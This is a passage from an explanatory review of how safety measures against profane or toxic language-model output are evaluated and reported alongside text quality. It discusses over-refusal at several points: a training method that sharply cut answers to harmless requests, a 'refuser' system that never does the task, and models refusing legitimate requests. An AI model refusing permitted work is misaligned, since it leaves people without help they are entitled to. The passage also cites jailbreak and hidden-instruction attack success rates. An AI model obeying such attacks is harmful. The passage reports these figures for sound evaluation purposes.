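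The exact figure depends slightly on the method. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which divides the permitted error between the upper and lower ends. If none of 100 outputs contains profanity, the interval's upper limit is 3.6%. Bowyer and colleagues consider this interval wider than necessary in most cases, but it contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level.

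All these calculations assume independent outputs, but outputs for the same prompt tend to be alike. An evaluator might draw ten outputs for each of ten prompts. In the extreme case, each prompt gives either ten profane outputs or none. If two of the ten prompts give profanity, the profanity rate is 20%, and the Wilson interval for 100 outputs is 13% to 29%. But the evaluator has only ten independent results, for which the interval is 6% to 51%.

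### The effect on text quality

Zhang and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference, and perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They compared the original model with the one that had been through both training stages:

| Measure | Model | 0.5% profane training pairs | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Original | 15.9 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
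| BLEU | Both training stages | 13.1 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| Perplexity | Original | 22.4 | 21.9 | 22.7 |
| Perplexity | Both training stages | 35.4 | 37.2 | 33.6 |

The 2021 study concludes that the method "does not significantly impact" quality, citing a loss of about two BLEU points. However, a loss of two to three points is 12% to 18% of the original score. The study doesn't discuss perplexity, which rose by 58%, 70% and 48% with the three training sets. These increases aren't negligible. The 58% rise, from 22.4 to 35.4, means that the typical probability the scoring model gives each token fell from 4.5% to 2.8%.

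The removal of swear words probably explains very little of the rise in perplexity, although it can have that effect when the scorer rates those words as likely. The researchers measured quality on clean input, and the original model produced profanity in only about 1% of outputs even after random changes to the input. If the safeguard changed only those outputs and raised the perplexity of each by half, the average would barely move, so the training must have altered many sentences that contained no profanity.

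It is harder to establish whether those sentences became worse, since nobody rated the outputs for fluency. A lower BLEU score means less overlap with the reference sentences, which may themselves be poor rewrites because a program constructed the pairs they came from. Still, both measures worsened for all three training sets, so some loss of quality is the most likely explanation.

The noise used in training is one possible cause. The researchers set the noise distribution's concentration to 10, which is very low in 256 dimensions. The average cosine similarity between a noise vector and the intended direction is about 0.04, so the noise points in a nearly random direction. Training a decoder to write the same words from such heavily altered vectors might make its output less precise.

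It is also unclear which training stage caused the loss, because there are no quality scores for pattern-eliminating training alone. If trigger-resisting training caused most of the rise in perplexity, a developer might prefer to leave it out, given how uncertain its benefit is.

The study reports no quality scores for word deletion either. The two published examples show that deletion breaks sentences, but they are too few to establish how often. Readers can compare deletion with the trained model on profanity but not on fluency, where deletion should do worst.

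The most important omission is sentiment accuracy, since Zhang and colleagues never report how often the model turned praise into complaint. A model trained to avoid profanity might stop writing negative sentences altogether, because many profane sentences in reviews are complaints. BLEU wouldn't reliably reveal this, because it can be high even for a sentence with the opposite meaning. Under the four-part evaluation of safety and quality on clean and attacked input, the study measures safety under attack well, covers part of quality on clean input, and reports no quality scores under attack.

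### Successful attacks inside the certified radius

To check their certificate, the researchers measured how far each successful attack on the trained model had moved the encoded sentence. The distance was larger than the certified radius in 87%, 91% and 89% of cases for the three training sets. They took this "overwhelming majority" as confirmation of the certificate.

The remaining 9% to 13% of successful attacks are a problem because they fall inside the radius, where the certificate rules out any attack changing the token. If the theorem is right and the radius is computed exactly, no attack inside it should succeed.

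Probably only a few attacks succeeded inside the radius, though a valid certificate allows none. If the successful attacks are the profane outputs among the 100 test sentences, there were 15 for the first training set, and 87% is 13 of 15, which leaves two inside the radius. The percentages for the other two sets don't fit their 19 and 22 profane outputs, but they would if the two columns had been swapped (20 of 22 is 91%, and 17 of 19 is 89%). The researchers may also have counted successes in another way.

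One possible reason is how the radius was estimated. Nobody can compute a smoothed network's probabilities exactly, so a program has to estimate them from noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and replaced the measured share of the top answer with a cautious lower limit, which kept the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1% per image.

Without the cautious limit, a small sample can give a radius that is far too large. If ten noisy copies all lead to the same answer, the measured probability is 1 and Cohen's formula gives an infinite radius. With the limit, the probability is only 0.501 and the radius is about $0.003\sigma$. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many copies they used or whether they applied such a limit.

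Another possible reason is that a sentence has many tokens. The probabilities at each decoding step depend on the tokens already written, and Ghitu and Wicker point out that a certificate for one token is unsound once an earlier token has changed. An attack that exceeds a small radius at the second token could change that token, and therefore the fifth, without exceeding the larger radius computed for the fifth.

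The tested decoder may also have differed from the certified one. The theorem covers a decoder that averages its probabilities over the noise each time it writes a token. If the researchers trained the decoder with altered vectors but then ran it once per token without averaging, the guarantee wouldn't apply to its output.

Finally, the proof itself appears to have a gap. To obtain the radius, it has to show that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most one unit for each unit by which the encoded sentence moves. The rate of change is:

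$$\frac{\text{rate of change of } p}{\Phi'\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)\right)}$$

The published proof shows only that the numerator is at most 1. That isn't enough if the denominator, a density, is below 1. For example, with a numerator of 0.5 and a denominator of 0.2, the rate is 2.5, and the safe radius could be as little as two-fifths of the stated radius. Any of these explanations could account for the successes inside the radius, and the published results don't distinguish between them.

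Even without any such cases, the check couldn't have shown that the certificate was useful. If every certified radius were zero, 100% of successful attacks would lie outside their certified radius. An evaluator also needs to know how large the radii are and what share of all attempted attacks fall inside them, but Zhang and colleagues report neither.

### What later certificates cover

Later researchers have certified properties that are easier to interpret. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures input changes in tokens instead of distances between vectors. On average, its certificate covers changes to about two tokens, or about six tokens added at the end, which is shorter than an ordinary sentence of extra instructions.

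*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies the class of an output instead of its exact wording, using a separate classifier to sort the outputs of models that take both images and text. For a profanity test, this would allow the wording to change as long as the output stayed clean. However, standard smoothing needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is slow for a model that has to write a full answer for each one.

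Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. Their method uses a small guide model trained only on text suited to the task. The main model proposes a response, and the program rejects it if the main model finds it much more probable than the guide does. For a response $y$ of $N$ tokens, a threshold $k$ and up to $T$ attempts, the probability of producing $y$ is at most:

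$$2^{kN} \times T \times G(y)$$

Here $G(y)$ is the guide's probability for the response. Suppose a guide trained on clean reviews gives each token of a ten-token insult a probability of 1/64. With $k = 3$ and one attempt, no prompt can make the system produce that insult with a probability above about one in a billion. But this limit applies only to that exact wording, and there are too many possible insults to add up their limits, so Emde and colleagues test a sample of unwanted responses. A lower threshold gives a stronger guarantee but rejects more legitimate answers.

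Certificates can also cover the training data. Ghitu and Wicker build on a method that splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote on the next token. An attacker who alters one training example can affect only one model. If the leading token is ahead by at least $2k+1$ votes, changing $k$ examples can't overturn it, so a lead of 60 votes to 30 is safe against up to 14 changes. Ghitu and Wicker extend this to calculate how many changes an attacker would need to force a particular harmful token or phrase. The drawback is that many models have to run for every answer.

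Some certificates are statistical limits on how often a model produces unwanted text. Nazeri and colleagues calculate them for one fixed prompt at a time, and can use a simple list of banned tokens to identify unwanted text. They also search for harmful outputs and add up the probabilities of those they find, which gives a lower limit on how often the model produces harmful output. *C-SafeGen* (2026) sets an upper limit on the risk of unsafe output, but it uses a guardrail model to classify output as unsafe, so the limit is only as reliable as that model.

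Such limits can be too wide to be of much use. *Lumos* (2025) certified how often two small models respond safely when a prompt comes with a randomly chosen jailbreak. For one prompt, the certified range for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 4% to 95%.

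## How are safety and quality reported together?

An evaluator who has measured safety, fluency and task success for several generators still has to present the results so that readers can choose between them. The scores can go in separate columns of a table. A plot can show the frontier, the systems or settings that nobody can improve on one measure without losing on another. The evaluator can also set a maximum profanity rate and compare quality among the systems that stay below it, or combine all the measures into one composite score. The same results can lead to a different choice each time, as three invented systems show:

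| System | Safety | Fluency | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Refuser | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Safety here is one minus the profanity rate, so 10% of A's outputs and 15% of B's contain profanity. The refuser answers every request with the same polite apology.

### Separate columns

A table with one column per measure lets readers apply their own priorities. Coalson and Hong tested RT, which trains a model to return to a refusal, on the chat model Llama2-7B. RT cut the average attack success rate from 14.2% to 2.2%, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 72% to 30%. A reader who saw only the first figure would probably adopt the method, but might not after seeing the second.

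A column can be an average of very different results. Coalson and Hong used six attacks, and one of them, GCG, accounts for most of the 14.2% average because it succeeded 58% of the time. RT reduced GCG's success rate to 3.5%. For PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, RT only reduced the success rate from 11% to 9%.

If one system is at least as good as another in every column and better in at least one, the choice between them is easy. None of the three invented systems has that advantage over another. B writes better than A and completes more tasks, but it also swears more, and the columns don't measure how much extra swearing is acceptable for each additional completed task.

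Column averages also don't show whether the same outputs score well in every column. A's outputs are clean 90% of the time and complete the task 45% of the time, so the share that does both could be from 35% to 45%. For B, the range is 65% to 80%. A report can give the exact figure by adding a column for the share of outputs that pass every test.

### Frontiers

Most safeguards have a setting that makes them stricter or more lenient, such as a filter's threshold. In Coalson and Hong's own training method, a weight called $\lambda$ controls how strongly training preserves the model's original behaviour on harmless requests. They tried several values and found that 1 gave the best trade-off. An evaluator who runs the whole test at each setting can plot safety against quality and join the points that no other setting beats.

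Suppose an evaluator does this for a filter and a steering method and reads off the task success of each at four profanity rates:

| Profanity rate | Task success with the filter | Task success with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 2% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The filter is better for a developer who can accept a profanity rate of 4%, and steering is better for one who needs 2% or less. A paper that tested each method at only one setting couldn't show this, and it could mislead. If it compared the filter at 1% with steering at 4%, steering would appear to complete far more tasks (0.72 against 0.40), although the filter does better when both are at 4%.

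A frontier rules out bad choices but doesn't show which of the remaining ones is best. It can't exclude the refuser, because no system can be safer than one that never swears. In the example, all three systems are on the frontier.

A fails a stricter test, which compares it with a random mixture of two other systems. Suppose a developer runs B but sends a randomly chosen third of the requests to the refuser. The combination has a safety score of $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.85 = 0.90$, the same as A's. Its fluency is also 0.90, compared with A's 0.60, and its task success is 0.53, compared with 0.45. Refusing a third of requests at random would make a poor product, so a safeguard that does worse has little to recommend it. On a plot, the mixtures of two systems form the straight line between their points, so readers can see whether a third system lies below it.

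Frontiers are also less certain than they look when drawn as smooth curves. With 100 outputs per setting, profanity rates of 2% and 4% differ by only two outputs. If an evaluator tries twenty settings and draws the frontier through the best points, some of those points will be there by luck, so the chosen settings need a second test on new prompts. A two-axis plot can show only two measures, so if it shows profanity and task success, a setting that produces clumsy sentences can still look good.

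### A fixed profanity limit

For a developer who treats safety as a constraint, like the maker of the talking toy, the natural report ranks by quality only the systems that meet a maximum profanity rate. The ranking in the example depends entirely on the limit:

| Maximum profanity rate | Systems that qualify | Highest task success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Refuser | Refuser (0.00) |
| 10% | Refuser, A | A (0.45) |
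| 15% | Refuser, A, B | B (0.80) |

With the limit at 5%, the only system left is the one that does no work. This result is useful if the report makes clear that neither A nor B is ready for this product. Naming only the winner would be absurd. The report should also list the excluded systems with their scores, since a developer may be able to make B stricter and would want to know whether it missed the limit by one point or by ten.

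The evaluator has to decide what counts as meeting the 5% limit. If 2 of 100 outputs are profane, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% Wilson interval extends to 7%, so the test doesn't establish that the true rate is below 5%. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are profane, the interval extends only to about 3%, and the system passes. Requiring the upper end of the interval to stay below the limit also prevents anyone from passing by running a small test.

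Clean outputs that the judge wrongly flags also count toward the limit. If the judge catches all profanity but wrongly flags 3% of clean outputs, a system with a true profanity rate of 2.1% will have a measured rate of about 5%. A limit also needs to specify the kind of input and, for attacks, the number of attempts.

### Composite scores

A composite score turns several measures into one number and so always produces a ranking. The ranking depends on the formula. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by how many there are, while the product multiplies them. The harmonic mean of three scores is:

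$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{s_1} + \dfrac{1}{s_2} + \dfrac{1}{s_3}}$$

If any score is zero, $H$ is defined as zero. For A, the three fractions are 1.11, 1.67 and 2.22, which add up to 5, so $H$ is 0.60. These are the results for all three systems:

| System | Arithmetic mean | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Refuser | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

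The arithmetic mean ranks the refuser above A because two perfect scores make up for a complete failure at the task. The product and the harmonic mean prevent this, but they protect against useless systems only if failure scores zero. If a judge rates task success from 1 to 10 and the evaluator divides by ten, the refuser gets 0.1 instead of 0, and its harmonic mean rises to 0.25.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for methods that steer a language model towards a chosen concept, has a language model rate each output 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The output's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An output rated 2, 0 and 2 expresses the concept fluently but ignores the instruction, so it scores 0, although its arithmetic mean would be 1.33. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. This scoring suits steering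 because a strong push towards a concept can easily make the output less fluent or less relevant to the instruction. To use the same scheme for a safeguard, an evaluator could replace the concept rating with one for the absence of profanity.

The harmonic mean stays on the same scale as its parts, so three scores of 0.8 give 0.8. Their product is 0.51, and a fourth score of 0.8 would lower it to 0.41, so products with different numbers of parts aren't comparable. The two formulas can also rank systems differently, because the harmonic mean penalizes a single weak score more. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have a higher product than three scores of 0.72 (0.41 against 0.37) but a slightly lower harmonic mean (0.71 against 0.72).

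Neither formula gives safety more weight than fluency or task success. A system with safety of 0.60, fluency of 0.98 and task success of 0.99 would have a product of 0.582, just above B's 0.578, even though 40% of its outputs contain profanity.

When profanity is rare, by contrast, multiplying the safety and quality scores gives little weight to further reductions. Reducing the profanity rate from 1% to 0.1% prevents nine out of ten profane outputs, but raises the safety score only from 0.99 to 0.999. This changes the composite about as much as raising fluency from 0.850 to 0.858. The composite is therefore a poor way to compare systems that are already fairly safe. An evaluator who still wants a single ranking could first exclude systems that exceed a profanity limit, then rank the rest by a composite of the quality measures alone.

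### The joint score J

The best-established composite in this field is the joint score $J$ from the TextDetox competitions, in which systems rewrite toxic sentences in neutral language. It combines style accuracy (STA), similarity of meaning (SIM) and fluency (FL), each between 0 and 1:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{STA}_i \times \text{SIM}_i \times \text{FL}_i$$

The formula multiplies the three scores for each sentence and then averages over all $n$ sentences. Averaging each score first and then multiplying can give a different result, as an example with two measures and two sentences shows. One system scores (1, 1) on the first sentence and (0, 0) on the second, so it produces one perfect rewrite and one failure. Another scores (1, 0) and (0, 1), perhaps because it leaves the first sentence fluent but still toxic and makes the second clean but unreadable. Both systems average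 0.5 on each measure, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25 for both. Averaging the products gives 0.5 for the first system and 0 for the second, which has no usable rewrite.

The average product of two scores equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which is positive if high scores tend to occur together. So $J$ contains information that the column averages don't.

A $J$ of 0.51 could still mean either that every rewrite scores 0.8 on all three measures or that about half are perfect and the rest worthless. Tran and colleagues' success rate, which counts only rewrites that pass every test, is easier to interpret but requires a pass mark for each measure.

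The organisers changed all three parts of $J$ for 2025. Protasov and colleagues describe the earlier version, in which style accuracy was a classifier's probability that the output is neutral, similarity compared the output with the toxic input, and chrF was a proxy for fluency. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes the new version, in which xCOMET replaces chrF, and similarity gives 40% of the weight to the input and 60% to a human rewrite.

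These changes can shift a score substantially even when the text stays the same. Suppose a rewrite has a style accuracy of 0.9 under both versions, a similarity of 0.8 to the input and 0.7 to the human rewrite, a chrF of 0.5 and an xCOMET score of 0.85. The old formula gives $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36$, and the new one gives $0.9 \times 0.74 \times 0.85 = 0.57$. In *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025) used chrF while developing their system, but the official ranking used xCOMET, so their development scores and their final score of 0.612 measure different things.

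The new style accuracy compares the output with $N$ human rewrites. Dang and D'Elia print it as:

$$\text{STA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{out}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[p_{\text{out}} \le p_{\text{ref},j}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{ref},j}$ are the classifier's probabilities that the output and human rewrite $j$ are neutral, and the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Dang and D'Elia explain that the formula penalises outputs more toxic than the human rewrites, but as printed it penalises less toxic ones. If the only human rewrite has a probability of 0.90, an output with 0.95 scores 0.475, while a more toxic one with 0.85 scores 0.925. The inequality probably points the wrong way. Reversing it gives scores of 0.975 and 0.425, which fits the explanation.

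Other participants describe the same official score differently. Lai-Lopez and colleagues define style accuracy as the share of outputs that the classifier labels non-toxic, and similarity as a comparison with the original sentence alone. Results for human rewrites give some indication of what the scoring program really does. They appear in Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026), in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, along with results for several systems on 600 Tatar sentences from the 2025 competition:

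| Source of the rewrites | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.878 | 0.825 |
| Tatoxa | 0.982 | 0.859 | 0.811 | 0.695 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.777 | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.579 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.904 | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.562 |

The human rewrites are presumably the same texts that serve as references. Their style accuracy is exactly 1.000, which fits a rule proposed by Protasov and colleagues that gives full marks to any output at least as neutral as the human version. A perfect score would be remarkable if it included the classifier's probability, because the classifier would have to be almost certain about every sentence. The human rewrites also score higher on similarity than deletion does, even though deletion leaves the rest of the sentence untouched. This makes sense if 60% of the score comes from comparing each human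 rewrite with itself, but would be odd if the score compared outputs only with the input.

The human rewrites reach a $J$ of only 0.825 because their xCOMET fluency scores fall short of the maximum, so the practical ceiling is well below 1. That ceiling and the difficulty of the task probably both vary by language. Dang and D'Elia's system came first in both French and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), with a $J$ of 0.802 in French and 0.511 in Hinglish. Readers therefore need a baseline in the same language to judge whether a $J$ is high or low.

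### What a composite inherits from its parts

In the Tatar results, deleting listed words had a higher $J$ than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.579 vs. 0.562). The columns beside $J$ show that this was because deletion kept more of the original wording and scored higher for fluency, although it left more toxicity in the text. A moderator who mainly wants the toxicity gone would prefer Claude's rewrites, but could not tell that from $J$ alone.

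The result also depended on the test sentences and the word list. Alimova and colleagues collected 701 new Tatar sentences, on which Claude scored 0.660 and deletion 0.585. Deletion also benefited from an unusually long word list. Lai-Lopez and colleagues counted 15,629 entries for Tatar in the competition's list, compared with 133 for Hindi, so the same method would probably leave much more toxicity in Hindi.

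Any weakness in a measure also affects the composite score. Dang and D'Elia write that, in the organisers' experiments, xCOMET had a near-perfect correlation with human judgments of fluency, but Protasov and colleagues found weak to moderate correlations, depending on the language. If they are right, one of the three measures multiplied together is unreliable in languages such as German and Hindi, and readers can't tell this from the final number. Errors can also compound, so if each of the three measures overrates a system by 5%, the product overrates it by 16%.

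Systems that choose their outputs with the same measures make this worse. Tatoxa generates 180 candidates for each sentence and keeps the one with the best combination of neutrality and similarity. It judges them with a toxicity classifier and a similarity model of the same kinds that the competition uses for scoring. The classifier may well mislabel one of the 180 candidates as harmless, and the selection favours that one. Some of Tatoxa's lead in style accuracy may come from this, and only human raters or an unrelated classifier could show how much.

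Dang and D'Elia go further and choose among three candidates by $J$ itself, using "the available reference neutral sentence". According to Lai-Lopez and colleagues, the test data didn't include the human rewrites, so it is unclear which reference Dang and D'Elia mean. If a system did have the test references, its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles new sentences, which have no human rewrites.

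### Who sets the weights

Protasov and colleagues' general formula requires only that the two weights in the similarity score add up to 1, so the 40% and 60% used in the competition are the organising committee's choice. The product also has implicit weights, since a 10% loss in style accuracy lowers it exactly as much as a 10% loss in fluency.

In practice, the measures that differ most between systems determine the ranking. Among the automatic systems in the Tatar test, the best fluency score was 6% above the worst, while the best style accuracy was 26% above the worst. Fluency therefore had little influence on the ranking, even though it is formally an equal part of the score.

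Readers can test other weights if the component scores are available. For example, squaring style accuracy makes it count twice. With the column averages from the Tatar test, this gives Claude 0.49 and deletion 0.45, which reverses their order. These figures are approximate because $J$ multiplies the scores sentence by sentence. An exact calculation needs the scores for every sentence, so papers should publish those as well as the column averages.

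Weights are easier to defend when they refer to consequences. A developer could ask how many failed tasks would be as bad as one profane reply. Call that number $c$, and leave fluency aside for simplicity. For every 100 requests, the costs of the three invented systems are:

$$\text{A: } 10c + 55 \qquad \text{B: } 15c + 20 \qquad \text{Refuser: } 100$$

B is the best choice when $c$ is below about 5.3. Above that, the refuser is best, so the developer shouldn't release A or B. A is never the best choice, for the same reason that it did worse than a random mixture of B and the refuser.

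The people affected may not agree on $c$. A company that fears a scandal might set it at 1,000, while a user who needs a translation might set it at 2. An evaluator who publishes only a composite score chooses $c$ for both of them.

### What developers publish now

Large AI companies also have to choose how to report safety and quality when they release a model. Their safety reports mostly cover harmful requests in general rather than profanity, and they usually measure quality by whether the model answers legitimate requests.

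Anthropic reports separate figures for safety and quality. In August 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that broke its rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, and listed refusals of benign requests separately. The Transparency Hub summary for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, gives both measures for disordered eating (Anthropic, 2026). Through the interface for software developers, the model responded harmlessly to 95.64% of risky requests, slightly below the 96.89% for its predecessor, Opus 5. Opus 5.5 refused none of the benign requests, which included questions about nutrition and recovery.

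The summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, has more such pairs. On elections, the model responded safely to all 300 harmful requests and refused 0.33% of the 300 legitimate ones, which is a single request. Another test covered 61 forbidden and 61 permitted requests about computer security:

| Model | Forbidden requests refused | Permitted requests assisted |
|---|---|---|
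| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 98.9% |

Haiku 5.5 is better than Haiku 4.5 in both columns, so readers can compare the two without weighting the columns. Smaller differences in this test mean less. For example, Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the forbidden requests, but its 3.3-point gap from Haiku 5.5 is only two of the 61 requests.

Other comparisons do involve a trade-off. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, so whether the change is an improvement depends on who is using the model.

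The summary reports some safety results for Haiku 5.5 without matching quality results. The model refused 82.6% of 112 harmful tasks that involved controlling a computer, but the summary gives no corresponding rate for harmless tasks of that kind. Hidden instructions succeeded against the model 7.1% of the time within 15 attempts, but the summary doesn't report how often the model finished the user's task during those attacks.

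OpenAI's main claim in its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the September release of GPT-6 Astra, is a "Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals. The term means that a system improved on at least one measure without getting worse on another. The overview gives no figures for either measure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail, with a table of safe completion rates (the share of responses and actions that the company's rules allow) and a "Safety Pareto" chart. The chart compares Astra with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on how often they handle harmful requests safely and how helpful they are on legitimate ones. Measuring helpfulness can reveal more than counting refusals, because a model can answer a question but bury the answer in warnings. According to OpenAI, Astra is also less likely to add excessive or judgmental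 caveats.

The choice of test cases can favor newer models in these comparisons. OpenAI built its main safety test around conversations in which its existing models did not yet respond well. An older model will look bad on a collection of its own failures, and a new model can look better only because it fails on different requests. The system card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts has the same problem, because OpenAI designed those prompts to work against earlier models. A fair comparison would also need prompts chosen without regard to which model fails on them.

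If a model behaves differently for different users, a report should give a separate pair of rates for each setting. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The cautious setting for those users and the more lenient one for others are two points on a frontier. In a separate announcement, OpenAI stated that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To interpret that increase, readers would also need the share of ordinary security questions that each model refused at the same setting.

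Both companies run most of these tests on the model alone, without the filters used in the finished product. These filters make the product safer but also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic acknowledges this for Claude Fable 5.1, for which it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's computer security abilities. It expects its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses, though fewer than when Fable 5 was released.

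## Does a safer generator write worse text?

Filters block some legitimate requests, but it is less clear whether a safeguard must also make the writing worse. Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) argue in *SAFENUDGE* that safeguards almost always involve trade-offs. Dong and colleagues attribute much of the damage to methods that intervene at every token, even when nothing is wrong.

### Why some cost seems unavoidable

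A safeguard that changes a model's word choices replaces its best guess at what a person would write next with a worse one. One of Dong and colleagues' test prompts is a news report that ends mid-sentence, with a man heard "yelling shut up you little". Almost anyone would finish that sentence with an insult, so a clean ending is bound to sound less natural.

When a safeguard forces an unlikely word, the text after it can also get worse, because the model has to continue from text it would not otherwise have generated. Retraining the model risks making all its writing worse, because the parameters that produce swear words also help produce everything else.

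### How small the cost could be

A very simple safeguard shows how little quality needs to be lost. Suppose a program lets the model finish a text, discards it if it contains profanity, and tries again until the result is clean. Every text the user sees is then one that the model could have written anyway. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of outputs that are profane, and $q_{\text{clean}}$ and $q_{\text{profane}}$ are the average quality of the clean and profane outputs, the average quality changes by:

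$$q_{\text{clean}} - \left[(1-\varepsilon)\,q_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\, q_{\text{profane}}\right] = \varepsilon\,(q_{\text{clean}} - q_{\text{profane}})$$

If 2% of texts are profane and fluency is scored from 0 to 2, a safeguard that changes only the profane texts can lower average fluency by at most 0.04, even if it turns all of them into gibberish. A larger drop on ordinary input means that the safeguard is also damaging clean texts, as the training method in the 2021 profanity study probably did.

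Trying again after a profane output takes more computation but doesn't reduce quality. The program needs $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ attempts on average, where $\varepsilon$ is the profanity rate. That is 1.02 attempts at a rate of 2% but 100 at a rate of 99%. An attack that makes nearly every output profane would therefore make this safeguard very slow, and the rare clean output might be strange. This makes the argument for an unavoidable trade-off much stronger for attacked input than for ordinary use.

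### Steering GPT-2 word by word

Early steering methods did far more damage than this minimum. Dong and colleagues tested several on GPT-2-medium with 284 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, generating 20 continuations of up to 50 tokens for each:

| Safeguard | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.788 | 5.60 |
| GeDi | 0.393 | 28.96 |
| CriticControl | 0.428 | 69.30 |
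| ContrastivePrefix | 0.176 | 100.18 |
| LLMSafeGuard | 0.124 | 7.85 |

GeDi and CriticControl adjust the probabilities of candidate words at every step. Dong and colleagues' own system, LLMSafeGuard, only rejects candidates that resemble toxic examples. Its perplexity was still 40% higher than the unprotected model's, although Dong and colleagues describe the quality as comparable.

The contrast with GeDi and CriticControl may be exaggerated. The unprotected model's perplexity of 5.60 may partly reflect repetition, since one of its published outputs repeats the same obscenity five times. Dong and colleagues also ran the competing methods using each method's original code, so the gap may partly reflect different decoding procedures. The figures for ContrastivePrefix come from that method's own paper. ContrastivePrefix places trained vectors before the prompt and doesn't intervene during decoding,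 so its very high perplexity doesn't fit the explanation that constant interference raises perplexity.

### Steering inside the network

Newer methods change a model's internal state rather than its list of candidate words. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. They fed in profane and insulting terms, noted which features responded, and checked by hand that those features were relevant. To steer the model, they subtracted a feature's vector from its internal state as it wrote.

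The study compared three versions of steering. Constant steering applies the subtraction to every token. Per-input steering applies it to the whole text if any token activates a toxic feature, and per-token steering applies it only to tokens that activate one. The study used 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of 250 outputs on a scale from 0 to 2.

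Constant steering almost eliminated toxicity in GPT-2 Small, but at a strength of 1.5 or more, nearly all the model's output was incoherent. The two conditional versions mostly preserved its fluency, partly because they intervened less, and they also removed less toxicity. Gemma-2-2B, a newer and larger model from Google, stayed about as fluent under constant steering even at the highest strength of 2.5, which lowered its toxicity score to 0.11. Conditional steering was no safer than constant steering for Gemma, and only per-input steering at full strength notably increased its incoherent output.

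An ordinary benchmark would not have shown GPT-2's collapse. Goyal and colleagues also tested both models on seven sets of questions, using constant steering at the highest strength. GPT-2's largest drop was about 6%, on a set of yes-or-no questions, and most other changes were within the margin of error. They conclude that steering leaves the model's knowledge intact and only makes it harder to find a suitable replacement word. That may be right, but questions with fixed answer options don't test whether the model can still write coherent sentences.

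They also asked a chat version of Gemma about the history of a swear word and why slurs cause harm. The steered model still gave informative answers but censored or altered some of the words, which they consider the ideal outcome. However, garbling a word is a small task failure when the reader wants to know where that word comes from.

### When zero toxicity means broken text

CausalDetox (Wang et al., April 2026) steers only selected attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. It selects heads by estimating the probability that toxicity appears when a head's signal is present and disappears when it is absent. During generation, it shifts those heads in the direction that separates non-toxic from toxic sentences.

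The experiments covered four models and three collections of text, which gives 12 comparisons with the unsteered model. Toxicity fell in all 12. The abstract describes fluency as preserved, but GPT-4o-mini's fluency ratings fell in seven comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in two. Perplexity rose every time, by up to 16%. That increase may overstate the loss of fluency, because perplexity was calculated using the unsteered model.

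Stronger steering had much larger effects. These results are for ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with human rewrites:

| Model and number of heads | Strength | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, 72 heads | 5 | 0.323 | 13.97 | 1.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 72 heads | 10 | 0.011 | 29.88 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B, 18 heads | 2 | 0.289 | 9.47 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B, 18 heads | 5 | 0.046 | 71.76 | 0.30 |
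| Qwen-7B, 36 heads | 5 | 0.381 | 12.93 | 1.98 |
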